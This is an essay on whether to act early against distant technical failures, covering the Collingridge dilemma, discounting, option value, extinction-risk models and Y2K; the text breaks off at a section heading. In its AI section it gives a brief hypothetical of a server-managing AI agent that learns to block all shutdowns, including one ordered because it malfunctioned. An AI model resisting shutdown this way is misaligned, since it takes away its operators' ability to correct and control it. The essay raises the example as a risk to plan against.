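# Planning for distant technical risks from AI systems, and whether early action is warranted

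## Why distant technical failures are hard to plan for

Engineers can sometimes foresee a technical failure years before it happens. A technical failure occurs when a system stops doing what people rely on it to do, because of a design flaw or conditions its designers did not allow for. An attacker may trigger the failure, but the weakness is there beforehand. Once people know of the weakness, someone has to decide whether to pay for a repair now, prepare for one, or wait. Money spent now may be wasted if the system goes out of use before the failure happens, a cheaper repair appears, or the forecast is wrong.

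Waiting also has costs, but whoever holds the budget sees them much less clearly than the costs of acting. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a study of hazards such as asbestos and radiation, observes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, clearly allocated and often short term, while the costs of inaction are vaguer, more widely spread and later. Economic reasoning can also favour delay, since a discount rate gives less weight to losses the further off they are, and waiting has an option value because it keeps choices open until people know more.

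*Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a short entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, gives reasons for and against prioritizing near threats to humanity's survival. People understand near risks better, and only the present generation can deal with them, whereas later generations can also deal with later risks. But later risks may be larger, and building capacity now may increase the total effort that goes into reducing them. The entry recommends a mixture of work on different time scales, which is sensible but gives little help with any particular risk.

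Planning for distant failures depends heavily on how long repairs and preparations take and whether the results of a decision can be reversed. Lead time is the time between deciding on a repair or preparation and completing it. Lock-in occurs when an early design choice becomes too expensive or disruptive to change, usually because other systems, contracts and habits have formed around it. Irreversibility is a stronger condition. People can escape lock-in with enough money and effort, but they cannot restore a lost life or make a published secret private again.

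### Four questions about a distant risk

Distant risks differ in whether anyone knows when the failure will happen, whether anyone knows how to fix it, how long the fix will take, and whether anyone can undo the damage.

A planner who knows when a failure will occur can work out when to start the repair. If the failure will come in 2040 and the repair takes eight years, work must start by 2032, or earlier to allow for delays. Some software failures can be dated to the second with simple arithmetic. For a large tsunami, planners have only a probability for each year, so they may miss the last safe time to start preparing without noticing.

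Fixing a technical failure takes mostly money, labour and coordination if engineers already know how to do it. Otherwise the lead time includes research, and nobody can promise how long that will take. Lead time also depends on how many copies of a system exist and how many separate owners must act. One operator can replace a part in one power station fairly quickly, whereas a change to a shared standard may need the consent of thousands of organisations. Each year of use also increases lock-in, which makes the fix take longer.

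Errors in the other three answers matter more when the damage can't be undone. Misjudging the date is tolerable if the system can restart the next morning with nothing lost, but much less so if people die. Early action can also be irreversible, because a large repair uses money that can't be recovered and may lock in a design that later knowledge would have improved.

### Four responses

Planners can repair now, prepare without repairing, set a trigger for later action, or fix on failure. Repairing now removes the danger soonest but puts the most money at risk. Preparing means doing work that shortens a later repair, such as listing the affected systems, doing research, agreeing on standards and training people. It costs less, and some of it stays useful even if the failure never happens. Setting a trigger means deciding in advance that a specific sign will start the repair. Fixing on failure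 means repairing a system only when it breaks, which is reasonable where the breakdown is visible, contained and cheap to repair.

A trigger is useful only if the warning sign appears early enough to complete the remaining work before the failure. If the warning comes six months ahead and the repair takes two years, the trigger gives no protection. Triggers therefore need to be combined with preparation, which can shorten the remaining work to fit within the likely warning period.

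American public health officials faced this problem, with much the same options, during the swine flu scare of 1976. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) describes how twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill in January with a new strain resembling the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. In March, most members of the government's vaccine advisory committee favoured making the vaccine and inoculating the whole population as soon as possible. One member proposed making the vaccine but stockpiling it until there was a clearer signal, which amounts to preparation plus a trigger. According to some experts, the director of the Center for Disease Control discussed the idea with a few colleagues during a break and judged it unworkable, because people would fall ill and perhaps die while the vaccine was being delivered. The worry had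 a precedent in 1957, when an outbreak came early and health services had given only about a quarter of the doses before infections became widespread.

President Ford chose immediate action and asked Congress for $135 million. About 40 million of some 200 million Americans had received the vaccine when the Center suspended the programme over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December the Center had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter. The stockpile would have avoided most of this harm, but nobody measured the lead time that would determine whether it was fast enough in a real pandemic.

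### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid harm from a technology, people must know that the harm is coming and be able to change the technology. These conditions tend not to hold at the same time, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, designers can change the technology easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, change has become slow and expensive.

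Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates this as a formal argument. Either society tries to control a technology by predicting its consequences early, and fails because the predictions are unreliable, or it reacts to the consequences as they unfold, and fails because the technology has become rigid. Collingridge's own example was the motor car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol, and now that these effects are obvious, the changes are hard to make.

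Collingridge called this rigidity "entrenchment", which *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) relates to lock-in. Entrenchment is partly technical, because technologies come to depend on one another and changing one requires changing many. It is also partly political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, stresses the groups that gather around a technology and gain an interest in keeping it unchanged.

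This problem applies less to a failure that engineers have already foreseen than the general statement suggests, at least where knowledge is concerned. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the tension real but less disabling than its starkest versions imply. Regulators have done well where a technology was new but the mechanism of harm was familiar, because a new kind of factory still emits pollutants that follow known chemistry. They have also done well with reactors and airliners, where exact prediction is difficult but a small number of competent operators can build in several layers of protection. They have struggled where the mechanism itself was a discovery, as with the damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons, which were already in wide use when chemists identified the problem in the 1970s. The article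 also counts artificial intelligence among the loosely defined technologies whose risks are hard to target with any single control. It warns that even in the successful cases, controls that lag and then catch up are good enough only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible loss in the meantime.

The dilemma itself is also somewhat vague. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify assumptions in it about time, knowledge and power, and note that Collingridge was not very specific about what counts as early or late. This is a practical problem for planners, who need to know whether the period when a technology is easy to change has already ended.

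Collingridge's remedy for the dilemma, in the 1980 book, is to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and then remove its effects at little expense. Collingridge distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling recount that Collingridge used these signs of inflexibility to assess nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

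Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without the predictions that Collingridge had ruled out. If no one in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, no one could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Future mistakes might also be too trivial to justify the expense. The objection is strong where ignorance is complete, but Croy points out that it seldom is. The effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of a petrol car in 1908. Where engineers can identify a possible failure and have some idea of its severity, they can at least roughly estimate what an easily corrected design is worth.

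Early action can also go wrong when flawed measures become entrenched. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a paper on global AI governance, cites the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, which, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the corresponding problem for AI the "evidence dilemma". As *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) summarizes it, acting too early may entrench weak or badly aimed measures, while waiting for fuller evidence may leave societies exposed to serious harm.

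### The risks from AI

Three long-term technical risks from AI raise the same choice about whether to act early. The goals of AI systems could go wrong as the systems gain autonomy, software written by AI could contain hidden defects, and infrastructure could come to depend on models.

Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour, and it may acquire a different aim from the one they intended. The difference matters more when the model works for long periods without supervision. Suppose a company gives an AI agent control of its servers and rewards it for keeping them running. The agent might learn to block all shutdowns, including one the company orders because the agent has malfunctioned.

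Software defects can go unnoticed for years. A model might write the same faulty counter into thousands of unrelated programs, which would all pass their tests and then fail years later when the counter reached its limit. A human programmer could make the same error, but would be unlikely to repeat it in so many programs.

Public institutions can come to depend on an AI system even if it has no defect when they adopt it. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* describes the pressure on these institutions to use AI for inspection, fraud detection and supporting official decisions, and how such use changes their routines and data practices. A benefits office might screen claims with a model for ten years and lose the staff who could do the work by hand. If it then discovered a serious fault, it could not simply switch the model off. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates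 Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies Collingridge's argument to such settings, where people may recognise the undesirable consequences only after significant harm.

AI systems are already capable enough to make these risks more than speculative. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation organisation METR that public models' AI research abilities are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long human testers take to finish it. Its original plot showed the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress is more uneven on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff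 found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR now rates newer models as borderline above its bar on such tasks, whereas models were clearly below it a year ago. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

The date of a distant AI failure is unknown, and estimates move quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Previously, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The repair for a single faulty counter is obvious once someone finds it, but researchers have not agreed on how to repair a model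 with the wrong goals. Some remedies, such as retraining a workforce, take years, so a risk that seemed distant when planners began their work may arrive before the remedy is ready. Whether anyone could undo the damage depends on what the system controlled, and in the worst case nobody could.

### What historical cases can prove

Because these risks lie largely in the future, people argue about them by analogy with earlier failures. A well-documented case proves that an organisation can ignore a correct warning from experts, or that a repair can take twelve years when its planners allowed five. It can also reveal the cause, such as a budget rule or a missing standard, so that readers can check whether the same cause is present elsewhere. One case can refute the claim that early action never works, but readers cannot estimate from it how often early action does work.

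Famous warnings are not a fair sample of all warnings, because people remember the ones that came true. The false alarms are mostly missing from the record, as is the money organisations spent on them. The first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* contained only cases in which warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. Its editors asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable.

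Hansen and Tickner later collected 88 cases that writers had called regulatory false alarms. Only four met their definition: the swine flu programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and a change in American maize planting in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. They conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced.

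The count supports the narrower conclusion that critics of regulation have often chosen poor examples. A case qualified only if a government had acted and scientists later became highly confident that the suspected risk was absent. Another third of the cases failed this test because the science was still unsettled. The alleged link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism failed it because no authority had restricted the vaccine, although the alarm was false and vaccination rates in the United Kingdom fell. That case is still relevant to how far warnings can be trusted. The 88 cases came from published complaints, largely from a handful of books and articles, so the count also omits alarms that everyone forgot.

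Even a complete record would also not show what would have happened if people had acted differently. Successful prevention and a danger that was never real both end without a disaster, so they are hard to tell apart, a difficulty known as the preparedness paradox. In the early 1970s biologists halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, assessed the risks, and then resumed under tighter laboratory rules, and no catastrophe followed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* concedes that one can read this as either sound management or a lucky gamble.

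Outcomes are also a poor guide to whether a decision was right at the time. Had swine flu returned in the winter of 1976, historians would probably cite Ford's programme as an example of foresight, though the evidence available in March would have been the same. Similarly, an official who set aside a correct warning may have acted reasonably if there were a dozen others that seemed equally strong and money to act on only one or two.

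## How discounting and uncertainty change the case for acting early

Anyone deciding whether to repair a system now or risk a loss in twelve years has to compare money at two dates. Economists do this by converting the later amount into a present value, the sum that would grow into that amount if someone invested it today at the discount rate. For an amount X due in t years, at a discount rate of r, the formula is:

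present value = X / (1 + r)^t

A loss of 100 in year 12 has a present value of 89 at a real (after-inflation) discount rate of 1%, 70 at 3% and 44 at 7%.

### A worked example

Suppose engineers put the probability that a system has a serious fault at 0.3, and the fault would do damage of 100 in year 12. Repairing the system now costs 10 and removes the danger. The owner could instead wait until year 6, when further tests will reveal whether the fault exists. If it does not, the owner spends nothing. If it does, the repair will cost 25 because of lock-in, and there is a 1-in-5 chance that it will come too late to prevent the damage.

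The expected present cost of waiting is the cost of each outcome, discounted and multiplied by its probability:

0.3 × [25 / (1 + r)^6 + 0.2 × 100 / (1 + r)^12]

At 3%, waiting costs 10.5, of which 6.3 is the late repair and 4.2 is the damage it fails to prevent, so repairing now is slightly cheaper. At 1%, waiting costs 12.4 and early repair is clearly better. At 7%, waiting costs 7.7 and is cheaper than repairing now. The two options cost the same at a rate of about 3.6%. Never repairing is worse than waiting at all three rates, with an expected cost of 21.0 at 3% and 13.3 at 7%.

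The probability that the threat is real matters about as much as the discount rate. Early repair is worthwhile at a 1% discount rate if the threat is more than 24% likely to be real, and at a 7% rate if it is more than 39% likely. Few engineers could distinguish a 24% chance from a 39% chance for a failure that has never happened.

The example also assumes that a real threat causes no harm until year 12. Suppose it has a 1-in-5 chance of causing harm in year 5, before the tests are finished. The expected cost of waiting then rises to 15.6 at a discount rate of 1%, 13.6 at 3% and 10.4 at 7%, and repairing now is cheaper at all three rates. A modest chance of early failure can therefore make repairing now the better choice even at discount rates that had favored waiting.

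### What goes into the discount rate

Economists usually build the rate for public decisions from a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, who published a theory of saving in 1928:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is pure time preference, the yearly percentage by which people's wellbeing counts for less only because it comes later. Income per person grows at rate g, and η measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. An extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

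The growth part of the formula justifies some discounting even if δ is zero. If people in fifty years are richer, a pound of damage will hurt them less than a pound of repair costs hurts people now. But this depends on growth continuing. The same reasoning supports a lower rate if the failure would itself make people poorer or if the victims would be poor anyway, and the rate could be negative if incomes fall.

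There is also a chance that nobody will be there to benefit, which is a reason to discount even if later people count just as much as present ones. Oxera's *Social time preference rate for use in long term discounting* (2018) treats "changing life chances" as a separate term from pure time preference. The British Treasury built its long-standing rate of 3.5% in a similar way, from 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophe and 2% for growth. A technical system carries a similar risk, because its owner may scrap it before the fault matters. If the chance of that is 4% each year, the system has a 61% chance of still being in use in year 12.

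Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments merely because they are later. Nicholas Stern took much the same view in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, and set δ at 0.1% a year solely to allow for the chance of human extinction. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3% a year, this gives a discount rate of 1.4%.

In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), the American economist William Nordhaus found that Stern's call for sharp, immediate cuts in emissions depended decisively on this near-zero rate. He argued that the rate should be consistent with the returns people actually earn and demand in markets. If capital earns 5% or 6%, a society could leave later generations better off by investing its money elsewhere than by making an expensive repair. The climate model he published soon afterwards set δ at 1.5% and η at 2, which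 gives a discount rate of 5.5% when growth is 2%.

Damage of 100 a century from now is worth 25 today at Stern's rate and about 0.5 at 5.5%. The Cato Institute's *How should we value future* concludes from the dispute that the chosen rate "dictates the results of any analysis". That is nearly true for climate policy. But pure time preference explains only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, and the rest comes from η and the growth forecast. Pure time preference also matters much less over short periods. An extra 1.4 points cuts the present value of a loss by about three quarters if the loss is a century away, but by only about 15% if it occurs in year 12.

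Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, defend a positive δ on moral grounds. They consider Stern's treatment unbalanced because it ignores agent-relative ethics, the view that people may rightly care more about those close to them. They trace this idea to David Hume and think it matches public attitudes around the world. The argument gives parents a reason to favour their grandchildren over strangers in the year 2500. It gives much less support to discounting by a fixed percentage each year, because affection does not weaken by the same proportion every year. People also lack such affection for many people alive today, whom public policy still treats as equals.

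Nordhaus's market argument has a different weakness. Investing the money instead of making the repair helps later victims only if someone sets up a fund and pays it out to them, and few governments hold such a fund for the failures they decide not to prevent.

### The rates that American regulators use

In 2003 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told American agencies to analyse regulations at a discount rate of 3%, roughly the return on long-term government bonds, and again at 7%, roughly the pre-tax return on private capital. In November 2023 it replaced both with a default rate of 2%, falling gradually to 1.1% for effects in the far future.

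On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to undo that change and bring back the 2003 instructions (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). OMB did so in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Regulators are therefore back to 3% and 7%, though some still test lower rates too. When the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026, it used discount rates of 2%, 3% and 7%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026).

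OMB has separate instructions for the government's own programmes. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 version of these instructions, which has a standard discount rate of 7%. For narrower questions, such as whether an agency should lease or buy equipment, OMB (2026) lists lower rates based on Treasury borrowing, from 3.4% over three years to 4.1% over thirty, before allowing for inflation.

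In the worked example, the two official rates for regulation lead to opposite conclusions. Waiting costs 10.5 at 3%, which makes early repair cheaper, but only 7.7 at 7%, which makes waiting cheaper. An agency that follows the instructions would report both figures and then have to choose on other grounds. At the 2023 default of 2%, waiting costs 11.4, so early repair is cheaper.

### When the early repair is the wrong one

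The discussion so far has assumed that early repairs work, but engineers who act years ahead may fix the wrong part or prepare for the wrong kind of attack. The further off a threat is, the less people know about it and how to meet it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this nearsightedness, and Owen Cotton-Barratt has modelled how it affects the timing of AI safety work.

Let p be the chance that the early repair is right, and W the expected cost of waiting. If a wrong repair still leaves the owner with the full cost of waiting, acting early costs 10 + (1 − p) × W. This is less than W only if p is greater than 10 / W. With W at 10.5, the early repair must be at least 95% likely to be right. Including the chance of a strike in year 5 raises W to 13.6 and lowers the threshold to 74%.

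| Discount rate | Cost of waiting, damage only in year 12 | Early repair pays if its chance of being right exceeds | Cost of waiting, possible strike in year 5 | Early repair pays if its chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.4 | 81% | 15.6 | 64% |
| 3% | 10.5 | 95% | 13.6 | 74% |
| 7% | 7.7 | never pays | 10.4 | 96% |

These thresholds are high, and they count heavily against early work on threats that nobody understands yet. But they depend on the assumption that a wrong repair achieves nothing. Engineers often learn something from a failed attempt, and tools or staff may carry over to the next one. If a wrong early repair still halved the cost of the later one, the 74% threshold would fall to 47%. Early work is also much less risky where the fault is already clear, because p is then close to 1 even if the failure is far off.

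### Option value and irreversibility

Waiting has an option value because the owner may learn that the repair is unnecessary. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the general argument in 1974. They considered whether to develop a natural area when its value in its natural state is still uncertain. A planner who leaves the area alone can still build later, but can't restore it after building. Comparing only the average benefits of the two choices therefore overstates the case for building, because it leaves out the value of being able to decide again with more knowledge.

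Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same logic to business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, but next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10%, building now is worth $600 after costs, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773. An investment that looks profitable by the usual test can therefore be premature.

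Option value favours putting off whatever cannot be reversed, which for a technical threat can support either waiting or acting early. Money spent on a repair usually cannot be recovered, which is a reason to wait, but the damage from a failure may also be permanent, which is a reason to act. The choice depends on which loss is larger and more likely, and on how much people will learn before it occurs. Economists sometimes overlook this and cite option value as if it always favoured delay, while environmentalists sometimes cite it as if it always favoured precaution.

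In the worked example, if the repair still cost 10 in year 6 and never came too late, waiting would cost only 2.5 at the 3% rate, because the owner would pay only if the threat proved real. The higher price of a late repair adds 3.8 and the chance of missing the deadline adds 4.2, which brings the cost of waiting to 10.5, slightly more than the 10 for early repair. If the owner could recover half the money spent on an early repair in year 6 when the threat turned out to be false, early repair would cost 7.1 and would be clearly better than waiting. This is the benefit that Collingridge saw in decisions that are easy to correct.

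Preparation can keep both options open. Suppose the owner spends 2 now on listing the affected parts and training staff, and this reduces the later repair cost from 25 to 15 and the chance of being late from 20% to 5%. The expected cost at 3% is 6.8, which is lower than either repairing now or waiting. These figures are generous, and some preparation achieves far less, so a planner needs to estimate how much time and money the preparation will save later.

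### When the discount rate is itself uncertain

People disagree about the right discount rate, and nobody knows what returns or growth will be in fifty years. In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that a planner weighing distant effects should calculate their present value at each plausible rate and average the results, rather than average the rates themselves. The single discount rate that corresponds to this average falls towards the lowest plausible rate as the effects become more distant.

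Suppose discount rates of 1% and 7% are equally likely. A loss of 100 in year 12 is worth 88.7 today at 1% and 44.4 at 7%, an average of 66.6, which corresponds to a rate just under 3.5%. A loss of 100 in a century is worth 37 at 1% and only 0.12 at 7%, an average of 18.5, which corresponds to 1.7%. After a century, almost all of the average comes from the 1% case.

The result holds only if the uncertainty is lasting. If the rate were drawn afresh each year, the effective rate would stay at 3.9% for all periods. Christian Gollier, a French economist, raised a more troubling objection in 2004. A planner could equally well ask how much a sum invested today would be worth in a century. One unit grows to 2.7 at 1% and to 868 at 7%, and their average corresponds to a rate of 6.3%, close to the higher of the two. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict in 2010 by accounting for how much extra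 money is worth to people in each case. A world with returns of 7% for a century would probably be very rich, so its large gains would matter less to the people living in it. With this adjustment, both methods gave a declining rate.

Newell, Pizer and Prest, in *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon*, start from uncertain economic growth instead. They choose the values of pure time preference and η that best fit evidence on future interest rates and growth, while keeping the short-term rate in line with rates already in use. This is less arbitrary than picking two rates and weighting them equally, although markets provide little evidence about interest rates a century ahead.

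For a failure twelve years away, uncertainty about the discount rate mostly leaves the choice between repairing now and waiting close. In the worked example, the costs of waiting at 1% and 7% average 10.03, almost exactly the cost of repairing now. Weitzman's result matters far more for nuclear waste or climate change than for a software fault due in the next decade or two.

### Fat-tailed risks

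The worked example also assumes that everyone knows how much damage a real threat would do. For many new threats, most of the expected damage may come from unlikely but extreme outcomes. This can happen when the probability distribution of damage has a fat tail, meaning that the chance of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse.

In 2009 Weitzman proved what he called the dismal theorem, using climate change as his main example. The theorem combines a fat tail with the Ramsey formula's usual assumption that extra income becomes more valuable as people get poorer, without limit as income approaches zero. Weitzman argued that people have too little data about the climate to rule out catastrophic warming, and that the probability of such outcomes falls too slowly to offset how bad they are. The expected benefit of passing one more unit of income to the future is then infinite,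 and it stays infinite at any positive discount rate because discounting only multiplies it by a fraction.

Suppose that each step up in severity triples the loss and halves the probability. Each step then contributes one and a half times as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total grows without limit. If each step instead quarters the probability, each contribution is three quarters of the one before, and the total is only four times the first contribution. The expected loss therefore depends on how fast the probability falls at severities nobody has observed.

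Weitzman took the theorem to mean that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can give false precision, not that society should spend everything on preventing climate change. The precision is false because the answer depends on what the analyst assumes about the worst cases. An analyst can avoid an infinite result by putting a limit on how bad the loss of civilisation would be, but the result then depends heavily on that limit.

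Nordhaus replied the same year that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the loss of wellbeing must grow without limit as income approaches zero. If there is a limit to how bad any outcome can be, or if the probability falls faster in the extreme range, the expected loss is finite. He also thought the assumptions had absurd consequences, since a society that accepted them would give up nearly all its income to remove a tiny chance of ruin from an asteroid, and no society behaves like that. In his climate model, economic catastrophe required a highly sensitive climate, damage that rose very steeply with warming, and governments that failed to respond as the evidence came in.

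Nordhaus's objection succeeds against the infinite result, but a small chance of extreme, finite damage can still determine whether early repair is worthwhile. In the worked example, suppose a real threat has a 1-in-100 chance of doing damage of 10,000 instead of 100. The expected cost of waiting rises from 10.5 to 14.7 at a 3% discount rate, and from 7.7 to 10.3 at 7%. This extreme outcome has an overall probability of only 0.3%, yet it makes early repair cheaper even at the higher official rate. But almost any repair can pass this test if its supporters may add an extreme outcome with a small invented probability, so the planner needs a plausible mechanism or evidence that the outcome is possible. Nordhaus's point about government responses applies only where the failure gives people time to respond.

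### Does a higher risk of extinction make prevention more valuable?

Human extinction would be the extreme case of irreversible damage. Philosophers who want to prioritize preventing it often stress both how much future life would be lost and how high the present risk is. Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that these claims are less compatible than they seem.

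David Thorstad starts from a simple model developed by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human life has the same value v, the risk of extinction in each century is always q, and nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − q)^i, so the expected value of the future is:

v(1 − q) + v(1 − q)^2 + v(1 − q)^3 + … = v(1 − q) / q

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%. The risk works like a discount rate, and 20% a century is equivalent to about 0.22% a year.

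Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and does nothing for later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × q. Surviving secures this century's value, v, and also the future after it, worth v(1 − q) / q. Together they come to v / q. The value of the action is therefore:

f × q × (v / q) = f × v

Halving the risk q is worth half a century of human life, whatever the value of q. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points and halving a 2% risk raises it by only one, but the future saved in the second case is ten times longer.

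This limits the value of prevention, but that value is still large. Half a century of life for the whole human population could justify a great deal of early spending on its own. However, the result undermines the claim that even a minute reduction in risk outweighs every other good cause. Thorstad notes that cutting the risk by one trillionth would be worth one trillionth of a century of human life, which may be less than the value of lifting several people out of poverty.

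If an action removes a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction of the risk, it is less valuable when the background risk is higher. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times more when the risk is 0.2% than when it is 20%. Thorstad also considers a model in which later centuries are more valuable because humanity grows. If their value rises with the square of time, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth nearly 50,000 centuries like this one when the risk is 0.2%, but only 4.5 when it is 20%. Without that growth, cutting the risk by 10% in every century would be worth only five ninths of a century when the risk is 20%.

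Supporters of large efforts against extinction have a good reply, which is that the risk may not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation gains the power to destroy itself before it learns to control that power. If humanity survives this period, the risk falls to a low level and a very long future follows. Suppose the risk is q for N centuries, including this one, and much lower afterwards, and let S be the value of the safe future. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

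f × v × [1 − (1 − q)^N] + f × q × (1 − q)^(N − 1) × S

The part before the plus sign is always less than one century's value. The part after it can be very large, because S is large when the later risk is low, but it shrinks quickly as the dangerous period gets longer. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% after that, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries, or 160 if the later risk is 0.01%. But if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth only a tenth of a century with either later risk. Thorstad's later version of the argument, *High risk, low reward*, compares this to someone with a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on survival makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, that person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

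The disagreement is then about whether the risk will fall soon and very far. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds this too vague to support a drop of several hundredfold. Greater international unity, for example, would give governments more reason to protect everyone, but a state with 5% of the world's people would serve only twenty times as many if it governed the whole world, and India and China each already have more than 15%.

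Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more detailed economic argument. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should move workers and research from producing goods to improving safety. Under some conditions, this shift drives the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the people most worried about extinction usually blame new technology. The result also assumes that societies spend the best amount on safety, but because safety benefits every country, each has an incentive to let others pay for it.

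*High risk, low reward* sets aside a possibility that is very important to many of these people, that an advanced AI system might end the time of perils by managing all the other risks. Such a system might equally be the largest risk, so it could shorten the dangerous period only if people first got past the dangers it posed.

A model with century-long steps also suits AI poorly, because the technology changes from year to year. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, therefore uses yearly steps and lets both the risk and the duration of a protective measure vary. A law restricting the computing power available for AI might last five years before a new government repealed it, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands. In one case, the universe lasts 10,000 years, and the yearly risk starts at 0.2229% (about 20% over a century) and falls to 0.01% after 100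 years. Halving the risk for the next five years is then worth about 29 years of human life at its present value. If the risk never fell, the same reduction would be worth about two and a half years.

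## The Year 2000 date problem

Unlike most distant risks, the Year 2000 (Y2K) problem had a date that was known in advance. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year and assumed that the first two were 19, so on 1 January 2000 they would read 00 as 1900. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem gave the example of a program calculating the time from July 1998 to July 2005. A faulty program could get 93 years instead of seven, and any interest payment based on that result would also be wrong.

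Nobody could easily predict what a particular program would do with such an answer. It might stop, print something absurd, or carry on and fill a database with errors that went unnoticed for months. Some chips embedded in lifts, pipelines, medical devices and factory machinery had the same fault.

*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes several related faults. Some personal computers could not move their clocks past 1999, and some programmers had forgotten that 2000 was a leap year. Others had used 99 to mark the end of a file, which would cause trouble in 1999. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer, led Deloitte's international Y2K consulting in the 1990s, so he knew the work firsthand but also had a stake in its reputation.

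### Why programmers used two digits

Storing years as two digits made sense at first. In the early 1960s, memory for a large IBM computer cost about $1 a byte, and a byte held one digit. Programmers entered data on punched cards with only 80 columns, and many early databases copied the cards, according to Columbia Engineering's oral history of Y2K. A dollar saved in 1965 and invested at a real return of 7% would have grown to about $10 by 1999, so even a programmer who foresaw the repair bill might have chosen two digits.

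Few people foresaw the problem. Alan Greenspan, who wrote programs with two-digit years before he chaired the Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that "it never entered our minds" that the programs would last so long. Official standards also spread the use of two-digit years. Loeb (2026) recounts in *New Initials, Old Issues* that a federal standard of 1968 specified six-digit dates and a national standard of 1971 allowed two-digit years, though both also allowed four-digit years. In 1971 the computer scientist Robert Bemer urged "extreme caution" over two-digit years, and in 1979 he warned explicitly that programs might fail in 2000.

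By the late 1990s a dollar bought about a million bytes, so programmers no longer needed two-digit years to save space. But new programs had to exchange data with old ones, and a program that used four-digit years internally needed extra code to convert them. Most programmers kept the two-digit format, and each new program that used it made the format harder to change.

### What delay cost

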